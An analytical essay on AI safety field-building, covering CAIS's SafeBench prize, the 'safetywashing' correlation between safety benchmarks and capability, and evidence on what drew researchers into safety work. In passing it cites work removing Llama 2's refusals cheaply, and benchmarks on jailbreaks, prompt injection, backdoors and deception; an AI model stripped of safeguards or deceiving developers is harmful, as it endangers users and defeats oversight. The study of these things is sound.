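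The prize money was also small compared with the work of building a benchmark. About 100 entries competed for $250,000, so the average entry could expect about $2,500, which covers the cost of an American PhD student for roughly nine days. That is too little to justify building a benchmark like Cybench, but someone with a finished paper could enter in an afternoon.

However, the winners are the entrants least likely to show any effect of the prize, because the best benchmarks tend to come from experienced teams that already have plans. If SafeBench persuaded anyone to try safety research, that person was probably among the 90 or so entrants who lost, and CAIS has published only the winners. CAIS could still ask the others when they started work and why. For a future contest, it could require teams to register a short proposal before they begin, or pay small sums for promising ideas and larger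 ones for finished benchmarks.

SafeBench may have had some effect on the reputation of AI safety. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside called "safety" a toxic word among machine-learning researchers. In *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025), Invariant Labs announced an award from "the prestigious Center for AI Safety". A company has reason to talk up a prize it has won, but Invariant would not have done so if the name had put off its customers.

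CAIS's earlier programs may also have influenced the winners through published research. The AgentDojo paper cites HarmBench, which CAIS developed, and *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which had won an award at CAIS's 2022 workshop. The Zurich group could use this work without applying for anything, though the citations don't prove that AgentDojo depended on it.

### When a safety score measures capability

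Paying for benchmarks can also do harm, because researchers will work to raise whatever score becomes popular. If a bigger model scores higher, a developer can present ordinary progress as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at CAIS, called this safetywashing and tried to measure how many benchmarks allow it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, began by giving each language model a single score for general capability. They took 12 common tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Those weights, called PC₁, give the score of model i:

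capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Tests that separate the models well get more weight. For the 26 models trained to chat, the weighted score captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests, so models that did well on some tests mostly did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues next ran the same models on each safety benchmark and arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer. They compared the safety and capability rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

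| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
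| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −86.0% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for the study, had worked on one of these, ETHICS. He had also worked on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which image models' scores correlated 97.9% with their ordinary accuracy. But scores on MACHIAVELLI, which was developed using CAIS's compute cluster, did not improve with capability.

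The formula a benchmark uses can matter as much as its subject. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 70% of answers right when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. A researcher using the Brier score could therefore report progress on calibration in good faith when the model had only learned more facts.

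Ren and colleagues blamed safetywashing partly on companies' public relations, partly on the habit of calling anything a safety team produces safety research, and partly on grant applications, in which researchers may describe capability work as safety work to please a funder. Donors who fund safety research therefore create some of the incentive for researchers to mislabel their work. A good benchmark should reduce the problem, but only if simply training a larger model cannot raise its score.

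Warnings from a benchmark's makers do little to prevent misuse. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes easy questions meant only for comparison with the real test, yet Google DeepMind has reported results on them as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues therefore advised developers of new benchmarks to publish how closely scores correlate with model capability and to design tests where that correlation is low.

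### Objections to the safetywashing study

A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that gave random scores would also have one. Ren and colleagues implicitly acknowledged this when they wrote that a low correlation is little indication of whether a benchmark is good.

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that accompanied the study, raised a more serious problem. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety work, so capability and safety can rise together even if neither causes the other. Developers could also change the correlation by choosing which models to include. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlation describes a particular set of models and is not a fixed property of the benchmark. He saw it as a starting point for finding which safety problems will persist as models grow.

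That reply is reasonable, but it means the correlation figure goes out of date. TruthfulQA scores seemed to correlate less with capability among weaker models. A donor who judged a benchmark by its 2024 correlation would have to check again a few years later.

Another commenter pointed out that correlation ignores the size of the change. If every model scores between 50% and 51%, the difference is too small to advertise as a breakthrough, even if the most capable models always score highest. The study's author largely agreed, so a prize jury should consider how much scores vary as well as the correlation.

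Later work has criticized safety benchmarks more generally. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu et al., 2026) reviews 210 of them and offers a checklist for designing better ones. It is hard to argue that the field still has too few, so donors now have more reason to pay for checking and maintaining existing benchmarks than for creating new ones.

### How the SafeBench winners look by this standard

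The study appeared in July 2024, while SafeBench was still open for entries. CAIS already required entrants to separate safety from capability, but the published criteria didn't include a correlation between the two. Calculating one would have taken little extra work for most entrants who had already tested a dozen models.

None of the winning benchmarks looks easy to use for safetywashing. JailBreakV probably resembles the other jailbreak tests, which had low or negative correlations with general capabilities. AgentDojo is a mixed case. Its benign utility score measures only capability, and the models that scored best on it also had the highest utility under attack, but in 2024 the more capable models were easier to hijack. A company could still mislead people by reporting only the two utility scores. Ren and colleagues did not examine benchmarks for trojans, so their results don't cover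 BackdoorLLM or Poser.

Cybench and CVE-Bench have a different problem. More capable models presumably score higher on both, as they do on questions about cyberattacks, and no company would advertise those higher scores as safety. The forum post distinguishes between benchmarks that diagnose whether a model has reached a dangerous level and benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores. Cybench is a good diagnostic test, and its use by governments explains why CAIS would reward it.

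But the argument that benchmarks recruit researchers depends on people trying to raise the score, and someone who tries to raise a Cybench score is building a better hacking agent. This can help companies find their own security holes before criminals do, and Zhang and colleagues hoped it would. Still, it is a strange way to bring academics into safety research. CAIS might have done better to offer separate prizes for tests of dangerous capabilities and for tests on which progress makes AI safer.

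### Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, ran a larger contest to create Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions in many subjects. The exam is not presented as a measure of safety. More than 1,200 people contributed to it, whereas SafeBench received about 100 entries, many of them from teams.

Scale AI provided the prize money. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, which appear to be the rules for this contest, say that organizers from both groups would judge the questions and that only people who wrote winning questions would receive awards. Scale AI employees could not win.

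A benchmark like Cybench takes a team months to build, whereas a chemist or a classicist could write an exam question in an evening, without any GPUs or knowledge of machine learning, and become a coauthor of a widely read AI paper. This explains much of the difference in turnout. Turnout is also a poor guide to recruitment into safety research, because the contributors didn't need to learn anything about robustness or alignment.

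Like Cybench, the exam helps safety indirectly, because governments and companies need to know how capable models are. It is a capability benchmark by the standards of the safetywashing study, and CAIS presents it as one. GPQA, an earlier set of graduate-level science questions that some researchers had used in safety work, had a 77.7% correlation with general capability.

Some contributors may have moved into safety research afterward, but there is no good evidence that they did. They had to find questions that leading models got wrong, which is a little like red teaming, and some might well have started to worry about AI when a model answered most of their best questions. Because the exam's paper names its contributors, someone could compare what they have published since with the work of colleagues in the same departments who did not take part. If one in 100 took up safety research because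 of the exam, that would be about 12 people, more than the number of SafeBench winners who plausibly changed subject.

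## Did the offers or language models bring researchers in?

Safety research was growing quickly throughout machine learning while CAIS ran its contests, so even an ineffective program would have had more entrants each year. People who run field-building programs think their offers helped cause this growth. David Krueger, a professor on CAIS's list of cluster users, credits language models for it.

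### Two accounts of the growth

The case for the offers starts with the obstacles researchers faced in 2022. Safety had a poor reputation, few courses and few respected places for students to present their work. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, useful safety research also often requires cutting-edge models, which are too expensive for many researchers outside industry to run. If a donor removes these obstacles, people who are already curious can start work, and their papers and benchmarks may attract others who never apply for an offer.

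Krueger argued in 2026 that researchers came because alignment methods turned out to be useful. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many things, but getting it to do them took skill. Training a model to do what its user wanted solved a commercial problem, and Krueger dates the surge of interest to 2020, two years before CAIS's first programs. He had always been surprised that so few researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it raises foundational questions that scientists usually love. That observation casts some doubt on Hendrycks and Woodside's plan to recruit academics with interesting problems.

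Krueger also remembers that before alignment became popular, he kept meeting students at conferences who wanted to work on it but whose professors called it a waste of time. This helps the field-builders' case, since a NeurIPS workshop with $100,000 in prizes might have changed some of those professors' minds.

### When the papers appeared

If Krueger is right, safety papers should have multiplied before CAIS's offers could have had any effect. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) did the same for 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including those three.

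| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Share | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | Not covered | |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together | |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | | |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | Not covered | |

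The numbers changed little in 2020 and 2021 and jumped between 2023 and 2024, so Krueger's surge appears in the conference record years after he dates it. Interest comes before papers, and early work on making language models follow instructions may have counted as ordinary language research, which could explain some of the delay.

The timing of that jump fits both accounts. Researchers submitted most of the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, which was 10 to 18 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and 7 to 15 months after CAIS opened its cluster. Meta released Llama, a language model that academics could study on their own machines, the same month the cluster opened. Annual totals are too coarse to separate the effects of events this close together.

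The events of 2025 are more informative. By April, CAIS was taking new outside applications to the cluster only from Schmidt Sciences grantees, yet the number of safety papers at the ten conferences more than doubled that year. Existing users kept their access and some papers were already under way, so the restriction might have taken time to have an effect. But the number kept rising in 2026, when ICLR and ICML alone accepted more safety papers than all three conferences had in 2025.

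Counts that define safety more broadly show growth well before 2022. *AI Safety: State of the Field Through Quantitative Lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, dates the growth from 2016 and assumes that deep learning was partly responsible. Donors had started to fund safety research by then, but CAIS did not exist yet.

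The exact totals depend heavily on how safety is defined. An earlier study counted work on robustness as safety. Of 1,882 papers that it called safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in that class. Both they and the LessWrong count worked from titles and abstracts, so relabelled papers would have added to both totals. Silva and Oduro discarded papers that mentioned safety only as a side issue, but a relabelled paper with a well-written abstract could still pass that test. The two counts agree closely, but both used DeepSeek's models and nearly the same categories, so they may share the same errors.

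### Growth where the offers didn't reach

American output of AI safety articles grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 119% in Britain, 139% in Germany, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. These figures come from the Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University data project that tracks English-language articles and defines AI safety very broadly. If the offers had caused most of the growth, safety research should have grown fastest in the United States, where 12 of the 16 professors on CAIS's list worked.

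However, China and India started from a lower base, and their research grew quickly in other subjects too. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives growth rates for research on self-driving and other autonomous systems, a field that AI safety donors did not subsidize.

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in autonomy articles, 2019–2024 | Safety growth relative to autonomy |
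|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 28% | 1.66 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.30 |
| China | 365% | 268% | 4.65 ÷ 3.68 ≈ 1.26 |

Compared with autonomy research, safety research did about equally well in both countries. Any effect of American subsidies is too small to see in these figures. This test is crude because autonomy research could be an unusual field and ETO's broad definition of safety research includes much work that CAIS never tried to encourage.

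Chinese groups were also working on topics that concern people worried about existential risk. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, over the six months before May 2024. Some tested language models for power-seeking. CAIS named no professors in China among its cluster users.

Field-builders can answer that ideas spread across borders. If a lab in Beijing uses a benchmark from a subsidized lab in Berkeley, Chinese growth is partly a result of American subsidies. But this answer makes their claim harder to test, because growth anywhere would then count as evidence for it.

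### How much of the growth the programs can explain

The cluster supported 32 papers by November 2023 and 77 more by the end of 2024. Even if all of these were safety papers at the ten conferences and none would have existed without the cluster, the increase of 45 would account for about 11% of the rise from 160 safety papers to 580. The true share must be smaller, because some cluster papers weren't about safety and most of the known professors had published on these subjects for years.

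CAIS credits its programs with 170 papers in total, about 13% of the number of safety papers that the ten conferences accepted in 2025 alone.

The LessWrong count was based on a search of the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, programs and funders, not only CAIS. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did, or 16%. Because the search missed around 10% of connections, the true figure may be nearer 17%. The list also included companies such as Google DeepMind, so even fewer papers were connected to nonprofits and donors.

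Donors and safety organizations therefore supported much of the field when it produced nine papers a year, but only a small part of it once it produced a thousand. Sustaining the field while it was small may have been the most valuable thing they did. Krueger recalls that when other researchers became interested in alignment, some grew curious about the existing research and the people doing it. The newcomers could learn from those people only because someone had paid the earlier researchers to work on alignment when it was unpopular.

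The 804 papers without a known connection are harder to interpret because some of their authors may have taken CAIS's course or used its HarmBench test for chatbots. One could count how many of these papers rely on a benchmark or method from a subsidized project, but the count would overstate the donors' influence, since researchers without HarmBench might have used another test.

The topics of the new papers fit Krueger's account better. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60% were about attacking models, defending them, controlling what they can do or testing them for threats, work that companies selling chatbots need. Only 14 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, although an AI that deceives its developers is one of the donors' main fears.

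This doesn't prove that subsidies have no effect without commercial demand. CAIS prioritized the robustness of language models, and it never ran the prize it modeled in 2023 for research on power aversion. Much of the work on deception also appears in preprints and blog posts, which neither count covers.

### What researchers say brought them in

The best evidence that field-building brought researchers in comes from people in the field. Asya Bergal made the case for it in a 2026 EA Forum post. She works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds programs that bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, mostly AI, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

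In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on these risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organizations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without being given options, and 60% named a program or organization that the team was funding.

| Influence | Share who named it among their top four |
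|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk | 11% |
| MATS, a research fellowship with mentors | 2% |

The result is more convincing because the question was open-ended and didn't prompt respondents to name a grantee. But the team sampled people who had entered the field or probably would. Suppose 1,000 students join a group, 50 go into safety and credit the group, and the other 950 find other careers. A survey of safety workers can reach only the 50, so it can't show how many of the 1,000 changed direction because of the group, or how many of the 50 would have entered the field anyway.

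CAIS's courses, prizes and compute don't appear on the list of common influences, though it includes some that only five people named. CAIS's programs were about a year old at the time, so their absence may not mean much. The respondents also weren't mainstream professors, the people CAIS most wanted to reach. Many had come through effective altruism, and 5% named the writing of the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

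Bergal also collected career stories from eight people whose work she thinks is important. One of them, Marius, founded Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception. Somebody gave him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for safety research. In 2022 he received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor close to effective altruism, and in early 2023 he joined MATS. These programs probably helped him start an organization sooner, but he had chosen the subject years earlier.

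Both explanations apply to Adam. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students and made most of his close friends there. He became more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved, and later joined MATS through someone he had met at the group's retreat. Even he might not be able to say how much the group and the models each influenced him.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. According to the analysis, participation was voluntary, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and their views of what MATS did for them are subjective. Every other source of testimony has similar limitations.

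| Testimony | Who gave it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's survey, 2023 | 329 people in the field or likely to enter it | People who joined a program and then did something else |
| Bergal's career stories | Eight people whose work she admires | People whose careers went elsewhere |
| MATS alumni survey, 2025 | 123 volunteers | Less engaged alumni and rejected applicants |
| CAIS's cluster survey, 2023 | Labs that had access | Labs that CAIS turned down |
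| Krueger's account | One professor who had long worried about AI | Researchers who never discussed it with him |

Krueger's recollections deserve the same caution. He proposed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that CAIS published, and he credits it with increasing researchers' interest and concern. He also had to infer his colleagues' motives from what they told him. But as a subsidized safety researcher, he has little to gain from playing down the effect of subsidies.

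The evidence lacks testimony from the mainstream researchers who now write most safety papers. Somebody could email the people who wrote the 804 unconnected papers from 2026 and ask what led them to the subject. An author who had never heard of CAIS would be good evidence for Krueger's account, and one who had started with the trojan challenge would be evidence against it.

### Interest from language models, means from donors

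Both accounts could be true if language models created the interest and subsidies determined who could act on it. Krueger's lab is a good example. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) announced up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at the lab he was starting at Cambridge. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, written by the same grantmaking team, reports that the lab had fewer than two GPUs per member and none of the latest kind. Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years for his research.

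Krueger had chosen alignment before these grants, so the money did not change his subject. It may have determined how many students he could take and which experiments they could run. The grantmakers say the lab produced publications that are widely regarded as pioneering, though they were judging their own grant.

This joint explanation fits PhD students best. A student who became interested in alignment after using ChatGPT still needed her adviser's permission, some training and a few GPUs. A free course could teach her the field's open problems, an award could help her persuade a skeptical adviser, and outside compute might let her start without using the group's budget.

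It also fits young professors without industry partners. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Academics who work with one of these companies may get access to its models and hardware, so a place on the CAIS cluster would have made much more difference to an assistant professor with four GPUs and no such partner.

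The explanation fits established professors of security and robustness much less well. They already had students, grants and a reason to study attacks on neural networks, and language models gave them a new target. It doesn't fit cheap experiments either. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Llama 2, Meta's next model, refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. CAIS lists the paper among those the cluster supported, but many labs could have paid for the work themselves, as long as Meta had released the model.

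If a student needed both ChatGPT and free GPUs to write her paper, it makes no sense to ask which deserves most of the credit. A donor only needs to know how many papers would not have been written if students had had language models but no free GPUs, because the models were coming whatever the donor did.

### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

A study of applicants who narrowly got in and applicants who narrowly missed out could answer that question. Everyone in it would have lived through the same boom in language models, but only some would have received the offer. For the CAIS cluster, it could work as follows:

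1. Reviewers who don't know CAIS's decisions score the old applications, and the study keeps the pairs of accepted and rejected applicants with similar scores.
2. Researchers list what each applicant published in the three years before applying and the three years after.
3. They classify each paper by its methods and datasets as well as its abstract, so that relabelled work doesn't count as a change of subject.
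4. They compare the change among accepted applicants with the change among rejected ones.

If the rejected applicants published as much safety research as the accepted ones, language models and other sources of GPUs were probably enough to bring researchers in without the offers. If language models and the offers worked together, the accepted applicants should have published more, with the widest gap among students and young professors without industry coauthors.

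A study of one program would detect only large effects. If 30% of rejected applicants and 50% of accepted ones later published a safety paper, the study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If only 40% of accepted applicants published one, the study would need about 360 in each group. CAIS had approved 63 projects by November 2023, so a study of its applicants would probably have to combine several years of applications or include people who applied to its courses.

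The method works less well for prizes. SafeBench had eight winners, far too few to compare with the entries that narrowly lost. Workshops suit the method better because they accept dozens of papers and reviewers have already scored the submissions, but they are still too small for it to detect the 2% shift that CAIS assumed.

The comparison would also miss anyone who moved into safety in response to the announcement of an offer, before applying. Accepted and rejected applicants would both include such people, so the difference between them would not reflect the move. Rejected applicants might join accepted groups as collaborators, which would make the cluster look less useful than it was.

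CAIS closed the cluster to most new applicants for reasons that probably had little to do with the quality of the people who asked next. It could therefore also compare researchers who applied just before the closure with those who asked just afterward, if it kept their emails. The comparison would have to allow for the field's rapid growth, but the two groups would be only months apart.

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* checked 17 programs, including MATS and BlueDot Impact, and found none that had published a control group, any other comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The 17 did not include programs run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which has not published such a comparison either. CAIS has some of the data for one, since professors applied for the cluster through its online form.

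MATS is probably the best placed to run a near-miss study. According to MATS (2026), an analysis of how the fellowship selects people, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and went through three stages of selection. The analysis draws on five cohorts of applications, mentors' evaluations and alumni publications. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also describes a combined score for applicants and a cutoff at the third stage, both of which a near-miss study needs.

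The cutoff was not strict. In one group, eight of the 14 applicants who had failed the second stage still made it onto a ranking by another route. Economists usually handle this by measuring how much crossing the cutoff raised the chance of admission and scaling the result accordingly. MATS would also need the later publications of the people it rejected, most of which are public.

The results of such a study would apply more to aspiring safety researchers than to mainstream professors, because most MATS applicants already want to work on safety. It would still be much better evidence than another survey of alumni. MATS is among the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, so Coefficient Giving could make the comparison a condition of its next grant to MATS.
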